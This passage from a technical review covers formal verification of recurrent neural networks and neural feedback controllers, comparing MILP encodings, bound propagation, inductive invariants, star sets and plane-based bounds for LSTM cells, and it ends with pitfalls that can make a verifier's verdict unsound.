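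This works because the solver removes the error within one step, before propagation accumulates it over many steps. Adaptive splitting with interval bounds alone would have given the solver a range for z that widens at every step.

### The Lunar Lander test

Hosseini and colleagues measured how much bounds help on Lunar Lander, a standard control task with a simulated spacecraft. They trained a controller with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. It receives the craft's position and angle and whether each leg touches the ground, then fires one of three engines or none. Wind makes the next state uncertain. The property to verify was that after t steps the craft's angle θ satisfies |θ| < ε, with ε set to π/30, π/20 or π/10 (6, 9 or 18 degrees).

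They compared their verifier with unrolling and with the recursive MILP alone, allowing 10,000 seconds per check. Each table entry gives the range of times over the three values of ε.

| Steps | Unrolling | Recursive MILP alone | Bounds, then MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 5.8–6.7 s | at most 0.1 s |
| 2 | 195–211 s | 13–20 s | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–14.5 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
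| 8 | timed out | 336–394 s | 193–287 s |
| 10 | timed out | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

At steps 1 and 2, bounds alone settled all three cases almost instantly. At step 3 they settled only one case, and all the remaining checks needed the MILP.

The paper reports a speed-up of around ten times over the recursive MILP at larger numbers of steps, but in its own timings, speed-ups of ten times or more appear only in the early cases that bounds alone settled. Where the MILP was needed, fixing ReLUs in advance made the check 1.3 to 4 times faster. This gain stayed below 2 times at almost every step up to the eighth and reached 3.5 to 4 times at the tenth. It may keep growing with more steps, but the tests stopped at ten.

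The direct encoding contributed more than the bounds did. At step 5, the recursive MILP was about 100 times faster than unrolling, and unrolling finished nothing from step 6 onwards.

The single success at step 3 was for the strictest limit, ε = π/30. This is puzzling because a box that proves |θ| < π/30 also proves the two looser limits, so bounds should have settled all three cases. They could have settled only the strictest case by showing that the angle always exceeds π/30, but the published algorithm never reports a violation from bounds alone. This one instance has little effect on the timings, but it leaves some doubt about what the software was checking.

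In another test, two or four agents had to reach landmarks without colliding, each controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 8 neurons. Every instance needed the MILP. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, which went up to nine.

### Exact for a model of the environment

The equations of Lunar Lander include sines and cosines, which a MILP cannot express. Hosseini and colleagues replaced these with piecewise-linear approximations. Akintunde and colleagues trained a second ReLU network to imitate the pendulum. In both cases, verification is sound and complete only for the approximate model. If the verifier proves that an angle in the model stays below the limit by 0.01, but the model may be wrong by 0.02, the proof does not guarantee that the angle stays below the limit under the original equations. Errors in the model also build up over time, as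 errors in the bounds do.

Making the approximation finer reduces the error but adds pieces, and each piece may need another binary variable. A safer method is to enclose each nonlinear function between an upper and a lower piecewise-linear function and let the solver choose any value between them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) combines such enclosures with MIPVerify's encoding of the controller. A proof that uses these enclosures also holds for the original equations, but a counterexample may not, because the solver may have chosen values that the true function never takes. The user should therefore replay any counterexample in the original system.

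### One step at a time or all steps at once

Bound propagation through time reduces its results to a box at the end of each step. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) compares this recursive approach with one-shot analysis, which bounds the state at step t directly from the initial set, through all t copies of the network. FABRIC calls the recursive approach "concrete" and the one-shot approach "symbolic".

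The boxes lose cancellations between variables, as intervals did in the earlier example that turned a and b into a + b and a − b. Suppose each step of a system also halves the results, giving

((a + b)/2, (a − b)/2).

The true ranges now halve every two steps, so the system settles towards zero. But if both numbers start between −1 and 1, a step-by-step analysis returns the same box after every step, while one-shot substitution gives the exact answer.

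In the running example, working step by step loses nothing, because the memory is a single number and the next step's inputs don't depend on it. The Lunar Lander controller keeps 64 numbers in memory, all computed from the same past observations, and those observations depend on earlier actions. A box discards these relationships, which is probably part of why bounds alone stopped working so early. The recursive MILP keeps them because it contains all the steps at once.

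Chen and colleagues prove that one-shot analysis is at least as tight as step-by-step analysis for a large group of methods, including MILP, the LP relaxation and backward linear propagation. These methods all minimise or maximise over a set of constraints, with separate auxiliary variables for each layer. Replacing an exact intermediate state with a box only admits more points, so any solution of the one-shot problem also satisfies the step-by-step constraints. The step-by-step maximum is therefore never lower than the one-shot maximum. The proof assumes that both analyses use the same relaxation for each neuron.

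The result does not extend to the forward mode of linear propagation. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample, a ReLU network trained to imitate a two-dimensional oscillator. Forward propagation gave looser bounds when run through two steps at once than when restarted from a new box after each step.

One-shot analysis takes longer because the network grows with every step. For a cart-pole system, in which a moving cart balances a pole, Chen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to predict the next state under a given controller. They used LPs to bound the predicted states. The step-by-step boxes quickly became too wide to be useful, and the researchers stopped computing them at step 8. The one-shot bounds were still informative at step 30. Computing the first eight steps took 161 seconds in one shot and 3 seconds step by step.

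A verifier can compromise by analysing several steps together before reducing the result to a box. Chen and colleagues recommend taking as many steps at once as time and memory allow. The verifier can also replace the box with a shape that has more sides, which preserves more of the relationships between variables. In a test with the oscillator, using eight sides instead of four narrowed the gap between the two approaches. Finding a good set of sides is much harder when the state has many dimensions.

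Step-by-step bounds are still useful for a quick first attempt. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, shows how to compute them with auto_LiRPA. The library bounds the next state over the current box, and repeating the calculation gives a sequence of boxes that contains every possible trajectory.

### Tightening bounds across time steps

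Feed-forward controllers have no memory of their own, but putting one in a loop creates the same problem. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, study systems whose next state is

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t),

where u(t) is the controller's output and A and B are fixed matrices. This update is just another linear layer. Several steps of the loop therefore unroll into a single deep network, with extra connections that carry each state past the controller to the next step.

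Their controllers imitate model predictive control, which chooses each action by optimising over a forecast of the system. A well-trained controller steers the state back to its target, so the true range of states should shrink over time. In their three-step example, only the exact bounds from MILPs shrank. The bounds from every other method grew exponentially with depth, but those from the tighter methods grew much more slowly than those from intervals.

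In the main experiment, Sosnin and Tsay tried to find how far a system with four state variables could move in a random direction within four steps. They trained 100 controllers, each with six layers of 10 neurons, so the unrolled network had about 24 layers. They computed bounds on every neuron by several methods and gave each set of bounds to Gurobi, with a one-hour limit for the final MILP. The relaxation gap in the table is the average distance between the optimum of the LP relaxation and the true optimum. The average time for the final MILP covers only the problems that every method solved.

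| Source of the bounds | Relaxation gap | Time for bounds | Time for final MILP | Solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 s | 933 s | 73 |
| α-CROWN | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| LPs with the big-M encoding | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| LPs with inputs in four groups | 3,134% | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| Solver, one layer at a time | 66,960% | 1.7 s | 809 s | 76 |
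| MILPs over all earlier layers | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The row with inputs in four groups uses the partitioned formulation of Tsay and colleagues. It had the shortest total time for a single direction, about 357 seconds, against 1,132 seconds for exact bounds. But bounds need computing only once per controller, and a user who wants the shape of the reachable set has to check many directions. By these averages, exact bounds take less total time when there are four or more directions. On hard problems, fewer directions would probably be enough, because the averages leave out every problem that any method failed to solve.

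α-CROWN took seven times as long as the LPs and gave slightly worse bounds, the reverse of the usual result on large image networks. Here each layer had only 10 neurons, so a GPU would have had little to do in parallel, and the depth made the slopes slow to converge. Analysing one layer at a time was fast but lost nearly all the benefit of the solver. Its window was too short to include the feedback that keeps the system stable.

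Depth makes it worthwhile to tighten the bounds. When Sosnin and Tsay repeated the experiment with controllers that had a single layer of 60 neurons, every set of bounds led to a solution for all 100 problems. The whole check took about 63 seconds with interval bounds and about 47 with big-M LPs, while computing the exact bounds alone took 431.

They also measured how far a controller's action can differ, at a single step, from the one that model predictive control would choose in the same state. Better bounds on the controller had less effect here, because most of the difficulty came from encoding the optimisation problem whose solution the controller imitates.

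### Which neurons to split

When a network has too many unstable neurons to treat them all exactly, a verifier can treat only some of them exactly. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, give priority to early time steps because an error at one step carries through all later steps. Their tool first propagates linear bounds through the unrolled network. If these bounds do not prove robustness, it ranks the unstable neurons by how much each contributes to the correct label's score, keeps the highest-ranked fraction, and splits those in order of time up to a fixed depth. After each split, it recomputes the bounds for all later steps.

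They illustrate this with a two-step classifier and invented numbers. Linear propagation shows that the correct label's score is at least 0.18 and that every other score is at most 0.21, so it can't prove that the correct label scores highest. Splitting one neuron at step 1 gives two cases. In the first, the correct label scores at least 0.23 and the others at most 0.19. In the second, it scores at least 0.27 and the others at most 0.17. This proves both cases without splitting the unstable neuron at step 2. Bounding the difference between the scores directly, as Gowal and colleagues did for feed-forward networks, might have avoided the split at step 1.

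Lin and Hong tested CIFAR-10 images fed in as sequences and handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes, and verified more inputs than with linear propagation alone. The extra time this took grew with sequence length and splitting depth.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, limit the number of binary variables instead. They represent the possible states as a hybrid zonotope, which is a MILP written as a set. It is a zonotope in which some of the shared variables must equal exactly −1 or 1 and linear equations can tie the variables together. CROWN supplies the bounds for each ReLU, and each unstable ReLU at each step adds a binary variable. When the total would exceed the limit, the method chooses which unstable ReLUs to relax by ranking those in all layers by the area of their triangles. With a high enough limit, the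 result is exact.

The method stores each state with the initial state that led to it, so it can also work backwards. Given a set of unsafe states, it can compute every initial state that reaches one of them after t steps. Zhang and Xu model both the controller and the system it controls as recurrent ReLU networks, so here too the results are exact only for the trained model of the system.

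## Recurrent networks over unlimited time, and cells that are not piecewise linear

A MILP can encode a recurrent network exactly only if the network is piecewise linear and runs for a finite number of steps. A rule such as "the pole never falls" covers unlimited steps, so no finite program can contain them all. The LSTM and GRU cells common in speech and text processing are not piecewise linear, because they multiply curved functions together. Verifiers can still prove many rules in both cases, but they aren't guaranteed to reach an answer.

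### Rules with no time limit

Hosseini and colleagues prove that verification over a fixed number of steps is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finds the right answer. Over unlimited time the problem is undecidable, roughly because a recurrent network whose memory holds exact real numbers can imitate any computer program. A verifier that settled every case could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

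Particular cases can often be solved with an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave. If every state in the set obeys the rule, the rule holds forever. To show that no step leaves the set, the verifier only has to examine one step from an arbitrary state in it.

In the running example, the memory is z(t) = ReLU(p(t) + z(t−1)), it starts at 0, and the rule is that it never exceeds 2. The candidate set is 0 ≤ z ≤ 2. Solving a MILP for one step, with the old z as an input between 0 and 2, shows that the new z is at most 2, because p is at most 0. The set is therefore an invariant, and the rule holds at every step. Interval bounds on p would allow a new z of up to 3, and linear bounds up to 2.5, so neither is tight enough to confirm this candidate.

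A condition can hold at every step without being an invariant. Suppose h1 starts at 0 and h2 at 0.5, and each step replaces them with 2·h2 and h2/2. Then h1 never exceeds 1. But 0 ≤ h1 ≤ 1 alone is not an invariant, because it permits h2 = 5, which would make the next h1 equal to 10. Adding the condition 0 ≤ h2 ≤ 0.5 gives a set that no step leaves. Most of the difficulty is in finding extra conditions like this one.

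### Guessing a bound that changes with time

No algorithm finds a suitable invariant in every case, so Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, search only for bounds of one simple form. If m(t) is the value in a memory unit at the start of step t, they look for numbers α and β such that

α(t − 1) ≤ m(t) ≤ β(t − 1).

The first example is a single neuron that outputs ReLU(x + m) and stores the result as the next m. The input x lies between −3 and 3, m starts at 0, and the output must stay below 16 for five steps. The guess is that m ≤ 3(t − 1) at step t, which holds at the first step. If it holds at step t, the output is at most 3 + 3(t − 1) = 3t, which is the guessed limit on m at step t + 1. The output at step 5 is therefore at most 15.

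A feed-forward verifier can check both parts of this argument. Jacoby and colleagues build a "snapshot" of the network at one step, in which each memory unit becomes an ordinary input limited by the guessed bound. Time becomes one more input, so the snapshot has one more neuron than the original network, however many steps the rule covers. The verifier checks in one query whether the bound carries over to the next step, and in a second whether it implies the rule. With a single memory unit, a binary search chooses the coefficient, loosening the bound when the first query fails and tightening it when the second fails.

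When several memory units feed one another, their coefficients depend on one another too. Suppose the first unit's new value is ReLU(m1 + m2 − x), with x between −3 and 3, and the upper coefficients are β1 and β2. The bound on m1 carries over to the next step only if

β1 ≥ 3 + β2(t − 1).

With β2 = 2, β1 must be at least 7 for a check over three steps and at least 41 for a check over 20. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a MILP to choose all the coefficients of a layer together, making the upper ones small and the lower ones large. The MILP has to cover every time step, but for only one layer at a time, and solving it was never the slowest part of their experiments. Marabou, the feed-forward verifier, then checks the result, so a mistake in choosing the coefficients cannot produce a false proof.

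In general, the method extends verification to long sequences but not unlimited ones. Each query has a finite time limit, and a bound that rises with time eventually passes any fixed threshold, so it can't prove that a value stays below that threshold forever. A bound with a time coefficient of zero can prove this, and such a bound works in the running example because z never rises above 0.

The invariant method is much faster than unrolling on long sequences. Jacoby and colleagues compared it with the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues on a small speaker-recognition network, and both tools proved every query in the main comparison. In a separate test with 180 steps, the invariant method finished in 2.5 seconds, while unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

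They then ran 2,850 robustness queries on six larger networks of about 220 neurons each. Each query allowed every input to change by up to 0.01 and compared the correct speaker only with the runner-up. The method proved 1,919 of them (67 percent) in a median time of 5.4 seconds and left the other 931 undecided. The table gives the number of proofs out of 25 for each network and sequence length.

| Memory units in the recurrent layers | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
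|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With only eight memory units in one layer, the method failed on nearly every input by the fourth step. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear bounds keep widening over time, whereas the range of the neurons' true values usually doesn't.

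### Growing a set or shrinking one

Hosseini and colleagues search for the invariant from two directions, without fixing its shape in advance. They compute sets of reachable states using bound propagation through time or the recursive MILP.

The search for a minimal invariant starts from the initial states and adds the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If a step adds nothing new, the collected states form the smallest invariant. In the running example, z is 0 at the start and still 0 after one step, so the search ends with the set {0}.

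The search for a maximal invariant starts from every state the model allows and applies the step repeatedly to narrow the set of possible states. Once all the remaining states obey the rule, only the first few steps from the true starting states still need checking. This search fails on the running example. If z starts between 0 and 10, the range never shrinks, because p can be 0 at every step, which leaves z unchanged.

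Other systems need the maximal search. Suppose z starts at 0 and each step replaces it with z/2 + 1. The values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on approach 2 without reaching it, so every step adds a new state and the minimal search never finishes. If the rule is z ≤ 2.5 and the model allows values up to 10, the maximal search lowers the upper limit to 6, 4, 3 and then 2.5, which satisfies the rule after four steps. Neither search is guaranteed to finish, so the algorithm returns "unknown" if neither has finished after a set number of steps.

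### Loops that never reach the goal

Some rules require something to happen eventually, such as a pendulum swinging upright. A finite run that misses the goal doesn't disprove such a rule, because the pendulum might still get there later. A lasso is a path that never meets the goal and returns to an earlier state, including the same memory. It disproves the rule because the system can repeat the loop forever.

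| Rule | How to prove it | How to disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Something always holds | Find an invariant in which it holds | Find a violation within a fixed number of steps |
| Something eventually happens | Show that it happens on every path within a fixed number of steps | Find a lasso, or an invariant that excludes the goal |

The paper's definition of a lasso requires a single path to be in the same state at two different times, but the published algorithm tests only whether the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap. Suppose a system can start in state 1 or 2 and always moves from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to the goal. State 2 is possible both at the start and one step later, so the sets overlap, but no path visits it twice. A correct MILP has to encode one path and require its states at two different times to be equal.

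Approximate bounds can support an invariant proof, because if an enlarged set of states is safe, the true states inside it are safe too. But they can't establish a lasso, because the apparent loop may pass through states the system never reaches. In the running example, the memory is always 0, but interval bounds allow z = 1 at both step 1 and step 2, which suggests that it could stay at 1. Hosseini and colleagues therefore search for lassos only with the MILP. When approximate bounds appear to show a violation during an invariant search, the answer must be "unknown".

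### Cart Pole and Pendulum

In Cart Pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Hosseini and colleagues tried to prove that the pole's angle always stays below a limit and that the cart stays within one unit of the centre. The rule as printed limits the angle on one side only. They tested limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees, searched up to nine steps, and allowed 10,000 seconds per check.

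A controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons passed the check at all four limits, so it keeps the pole balanced indefinitely in the piecewise-linear model of the cart. Each check took less than 12 seconds. A controller with a single layer of 16 neurons failed at all four limits, and each check took less than three seconds.

A single layer of 32 neurons gave less orderly results. The verifier found a minimal invariant for the 4.5-degree limit in 41 seconds, but needed 7,571 seconds at 9 degrees and timed out at 6 and 18. An invariant that keeps the pole within 4.5 degrees also proves the three looser limits, so those checks should have been no harder. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

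For Pendulum, the rule was that the free end eventually reaches a height of at least 1 − ε, with ε between 0.01 and 0.15. The search covered up to 20 steps, and bound propagation alone settled none of the checks. The controller with 20 recurrent neurons took between 36 minutes and almost two hours per check. The controller with two layers of 10 neurons took about 2 hours 24 minutes for the easiest goal and timed out on the other three. As with a timeout, the answer remains unknown if the search reaches 20 steps without finding a proof or a lasso.

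Each of these networks has at most 32 recurrent neurons. Proofs over unlimited time are possible for controllers this small, but the running times are hard to predict from the network's size or the rule's strictness.

### Star sets

Star-set reachability is an alternative to the MILP for recurrent networks built from ReLUs. A star set describes the possible states as

c + a1v1 + … + anvn,

where c is a fixed centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and the a's are variables that satisfy a list of linear constraints. If the constraints only keep each variable between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. A linear layer changes c and the vectors but leaves the constraints alone, so it introduces no error. At an unstable ReLU, the exact method splits the star in two and adds z ≥ 0 to one half and z ≤ 0 to the other. An approximate version keeps a single star and encloses the ReLU in its triangle.

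For a recurrent network, the analysis combines the memory's star with the next input's star, and their shared variables preserve relationships that a box would lose. In the running example, splitting on the sign of x2 − x1 gives one star where p = −2x1 and another where p = −x1 − x2. An LP shows that p is at most 0 in both, so the memory's star shrinks to the single point 0, which is again the minimal invariant.

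The number of stars can double at every unstable neuron and every time step, just as the search tree of a MILP solver can. The exact method has to propagate every star, but it can process them in parallel, and it produces the whole set of reachable states instead of an answer to one question.

### Why gated cells have no exact MILP

A long short-term memory (LSTM) cell carries two vectors from step to step, the cell state c and the hidden state h. It computes four vectors f, i, o and g as linear functions of the current input and the previous h, and then updates each coordinate by

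c(t) = σ(f)·c(t−1) + σ(i)·tanh(g)

h(t) = σ(o)·tanh(c(t)).

The sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate. The cell discards its old state when σ(f) is close to 0 and keeps it when σ(f) is close to 1. The function tanh has a similar S-shape but ranges from −1 to 1. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has fewer gates.

Once a MILP's binary variables are fixed, its constraints describe a region with flat faces. A MILP with k binary variables can therefore describe at most 2^k such regions, and no finite number of them matches a curved surface such as σ(x)·tanh(y). The product of two variables, as in σ(f)·c(t−1), is also curved, so replacing σ and tanh with piecewise-linear functions would not be enough.

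### Bounding a product between two planes

Linear bound propagation needs only a plane above the surface and a plane below it. Take the product σ(x)·y, with x between −2 and 2 and y between −1 and 1. The gate σ(x) then lies between 0.119 and 0.881, and its midpoint is 0.5. Since σ(x) differs from 0.5 by at most 0.381,

0.5y − 0.381 ≤ σ(x)·y ≤ 0.5y + 0.381.

Interval arithmetic gives only a range from −0.881 to 0.881 and does not track how the product depends on y. If a later layer subtracts 0.5y, the planes bound the result within ±0.381, while intervals allow ±1.381. Once such planes replace the product, backward substitution works as it does in CROWN.

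The early tools differ in how they find the planes. *POPQORN* (2019) gives robustness guarantees for plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. According to *DiffRNN* (2020), POPQORN searches for the coefficients of each plane by gradient descent, which is slow because a network contains so many products.

*Cert-RNN*, by Du, Ji and colleagues, replaced this search with formulas. It uses zonotopes, which require the upper and lower planes to be parallel, as in the example above. The formulas cover nine cases for σ(x)·tanh(y), depending on the ranges of x and y, and three for a sigmoid multiplied by a plain variable. They bound σ(x)·tanh(y) as a single function, because bounding the sigmoid, the tanh and the product separately would add three errors instead of one.

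*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces Prover, a tool that lets the two planes tilt differently. For the lower plane, Prover samples 100 points on the surface and solves an LP whose three variables are the plane's coefficients. The LP finds the plane that stays below all the sampled points with the smallest total gap. This plane may still rise above the surface between samples, so Prover lowers it by the largest violation, which it computes exactly by checking the corners of the region and the points where the relevant derivatives are zero.

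In the example above, suppose the samples missed the corners and the LP returned 0.5y − 0.3. At x = 2 and y = −1 this plane has height −0.8, but the surface is at −0.881. Lowering the plane by 0.081 makes it valid everywhere.

Prover can also refine its planes for the rule being verified. It repeats the sampling on four triangular parts of the region but keeps each plane valid over the whole region. Together with the original planes, this gives five lower planes and five upper ones. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so Prover adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the final margin, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

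### Certified radii

These tools measure robustness by a certified radius, the largest input change for which the tool can prove that the label stays the same. Du and colleagues calculated radii for 1,000 correctly classified test inputs per network, changing one time step of the sequence at a time and keeping the smallest result. The table gives average radii for handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last number in each model's name is its number of hidden units. (The paper describes the middle number as layers in one place and as time steps in another.)

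| Model | POPQORN: radius | Cert-RNN: radius | POPQORN: time | Cert-RNN: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-2-32 | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 0.13 min | 0.61 min |
| LSTM-1-32 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 47 min | 2.7 min |
| LSTM-1-128 | 0.0143 | 0.0184 | 53 min | 4.0 min |
| LSTM-4-32 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 552 min | 29 min |
| LSTM-7-32 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,523 min | 91 min |

The paper's headline result, that Cert-RNN's radius was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's, comes from the model in the first row. In an 8-bit image, this is a change of about four brightness steps instead of two. However, that model is a plain tanh network with no gates. Across the nine LSTMs tested, Cert-RNN's radius was only 2 to 29 percent larger than POPQORN's. For LSTMs, Cert-RNN mainly improved speed, by a factor of roughly 11 to 21.

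Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on ten images of digits, using an LSTM with 32 hidden units that read each image in seven slices. Prover certified larger radii than POPQORN for every slice. Certifying against changes to the first slice took an average of 65 seconds with Prover's single planes, 348 seconds with its refined planes and 2,160 seconds with POPQORN. The first slice had smaller radii than later ones because its approximation error passes through every later step.

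Refinement helped more as the allowed pixel changes grew. On another digit network, with every pixel allowed to change by 0.013, single planes certified 39 percent of the images and refined planes certified 89 percent. Refined planes certified fewer images when the sequences were longer. For one-layer networks with 32 hidden units and a change of 0.01, they certified 91 percent of the images when the network read each image in four slices, but 63 percent when it read each in seven.

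All these results date from 2019 to 2021. They are lower bounds on robustness, so a network with a certified radius of 0.0187 may also be robust to changes of 0.02.

### Choosing both planes together

In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) present DeepPrism, a newer tool that keeps Prover's overall method but chooses the upper and lower planes in one LP. They minimise the volume between the planes, which equals the area of the input rectangle times the gap between the planes at its centre. Among pairs with similar volumes, they prefer flatter planes. In the example with σ(x)·y, the lower planes 0.5y − 0.381 and −0.1x + 0.3y − 0.381 are both valid and have the same height at the centre, but the second varies less across the rectangle.

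For an LSTM with one layer of 32 units that reads digit images in four slices, Prover certified 45 percent of the images and DeepPrism 83 percent when each pixel could change by up to 0.012 and both tools used single planes. With seven slices, they certified 14 and 53 percent. On speech commands, DeepPrism's gain over Prover was at most two percentage points. When both tools averaged several planes, their results were nearly the same, so better initial planes and refinement seem to correct much of the same error.

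How the region is divided made a larger difference. For a two-layer network and a change of 0.020, DeepPrism certified 20 percent of the images when it used Prover's division into four triangles and 64 percent when it used 16 rectangles. The time rose from 22 to 38 seconds.

### A route back to MILP

A verifier can still use a MILP if it replaces each curved function with straight pieces and allows for the error, as FABRIC does with the equations of a controller's environment. If s(x) is a piecewise-linear approximation of σ(x) that is never wrong by more than e, the MILP includes

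s(x) − e ≤ a ≤ s(x) + e

and lets the solver choose any a in that range. As with FABRIC, a proof also holds for the original cell, but the user has to replay any counterexample. An older encoding described in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* follows the same principle. It matches intervals of a sigmoid's input with intervals of its output, which gives linear constraints that a solver can handle.

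The margin e must be a guaranteed bound on the error. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) obtains one by sampling the error at evenly spaced points and using the functions' slopes to bound the error between them. The slope of σ is between 0 and 0.25, and that of tanh is between 0 and 1. The paper uses quadratic approximations, but the argument also works for straight lines. If a linear piece approximating σ has slope 0.2, the error changes by at most 0.2 per unit of x. With samples 0.01 apart, every point is within 0.005 of a sample, so the error there is at most 0.001 larger than the largest sampled error. Adding 0.001 to that largest error therefore gives a safe margin.

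Products need one more step, which uses the identity

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4.

Each square depends on a single quantity, so line segments can approximate it too. If a is between 0 and 1 and b is between −1 and 1, then a + b and a − b both lie between −1 and 2. Dividing each range into six intervals of width 0.5 keeps the error in the product within about 0.016.

The difficulty is the number of binary variables. Each product needs 12, one per piece. An LSTM layer with 32 hidden units contains 96 products, so it needs 1,152 binary variables per time step, excluding any for the sigmoids and tanhs. A layer of 32 ReLUs needs at most 32. POPQORN, Cert-RNN, Prover and DeepPrism all use planes or zonotopes instead. The MILP seems most practical for very small cells, or for the few products that contribute most of the error.

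### Gated cells over unlimited time

Gated cells have an advantage over ReLU networks when a rule has no time limit, because σ and tanh are bounded. Suppose the forget gate σ(f) never exceeds F and the input gate σ(i) never exceeds I. Then

|c(t)| ≤ F·|c(t−1)| + I.

If F is below 1, the set |c| ≤ I/(1 − F) is an inductive invariant. With F = 0.9 and I = 0.8, a cell state that starts between −8 and 8 stays there forever. Such an F exists whenever the inputs are bounded, because the hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, which limits f. This set may be far too wide to prove a useful rule, but a verifier can start from it and shrink it, as in the search for a maximal invariant.

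*Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) uses similar limits on the gates to derive conditions for input-to-state stability. In a stable network, the effect of the starting state fades with time, and bounded inputs keep the state bounded. Stability alone does not prove a rule about the outputs.

There is little recent work on verifying gated cells. *STR-Cert* (2024) reuses Prover's planes in networks that read text from images, and a literature search found only one new verifier for gated cells from 2025 or 2026, DeepPrism. A brief search found no verifiers with experimental results for state-space models, a newer family of sequence models that includes Mamba. Hosseini and colleagues say their framework covers LSTMs and Mamba, but they tested only plain recurrent and feed-forward controllers. Mamba's memory update multiplies the old memory by factors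 that depend on the input, so it has no exact MILP encoding either. State-space models with fixed matrices update their memory linearly and should be easier to encode.

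## Checking that a verdict can be trusted

When a MILP uses bounds from propagation, a loose bound slows the search but leaves the answer correct. A bound that is even slightly too tight removes real inputs from the problem, and if those include every counterexample, the solver reports a false rule as proved.

### Invalid bounds

The first neuron of the running example, y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1), has exact pre-activation bounds −1 and 1. The rule that y1 never exceeds 0.75 is false, because y1 = 1 at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. The table shows the effect of using different upper bounds u in the big-M constraints.

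| Upper bound u | LP relaxation: y1 at most | MILP: y1 at most | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (too loose) | 1.33 | 1 | Violated, correctly |
| 1 (exact) | 1 | 1 | Violated, correctly |
| 0.5 (too tight) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Proved, wrongly |

With u = 0.5, the constraint y1 ≤ 0.5δ keeps y1 at or below 0.5. Since y1 must also be at least x2 − x1, no input with x2 − x1 above 0.5 satisfies the constraints. The program therefore excludes an eighth of the unit square, including every counterexample.

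An invalid bound also spreads, because the verifier computes each layer's bounds from those of earlier layers. If the error makes an unstable neuron look stable, the verifier replaces the neuron with the wrong linear equation, and the solver may then return a false proof or a false counterexample. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but this check can't detect a false proof. Contradictory bounds, such as l = 1 and u = 0, are worse because they leave the program with no solutions. A verifier that searches for counterexamples then reports that the rule holds, whatever the rule is.

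A quick test is to run the network on random inputs and check that every neuron stays within its bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, one of the 2026 competition tools, includes a check of this kind. In the example, one random input in eight would expose the bad bound. If u were too low by only a millionth, random inputs would almost never expose the error.

### A faulty test in a published algorithm

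A verifier can compute valid bounds and still give a wrong verdict if it compares them with the rule incorrectly. The bound-propagation algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues published for recurrent agents makes this mistake in its last step. Given a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, the algorithm must decide whether c·x ≤ d for every x in the box. It returns "true" if c·l ≤ d and c·u ≤ d.

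With l = (0, 0), u = (1, 1), c = (1, −1) and d = 0, the rule is x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Both c·l and c·u are 0, and the algorithm accepts. But the point (1, 0) is in the box and violates the rule, because x1 − x2 = 1 there.

The correct test finds the largest value of c·x over the box by using the upper bound u for each positive coefficient and the lower bound l for each negative one, as interval propagation does. Here the largest value is 1·1 + (−1)·0 = 1, which is above 0, so the answer should be "unknown".

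The published test is valid when all the non-zero coefficients have the same sign, because the largest value is then at one of the two corners it checks. Any inequality in a single variable meets this condition. The Lunar Lander rule, |θ| < ε, consists of two such inequalities, so the mistake would not have affected those results even if the software contained it. The mistake would affect a rule that compares two positions, such as "agent 1 stays to the left of agent 2". A programmer can catch this kind of error by comparing the test with a brute-force check of every corner on small random boxes.

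### Rounding and solver tolerances

The proofs behind these methods assume exact real numbers, but a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding occurs both when the network runs and when the verifier does its calculations.

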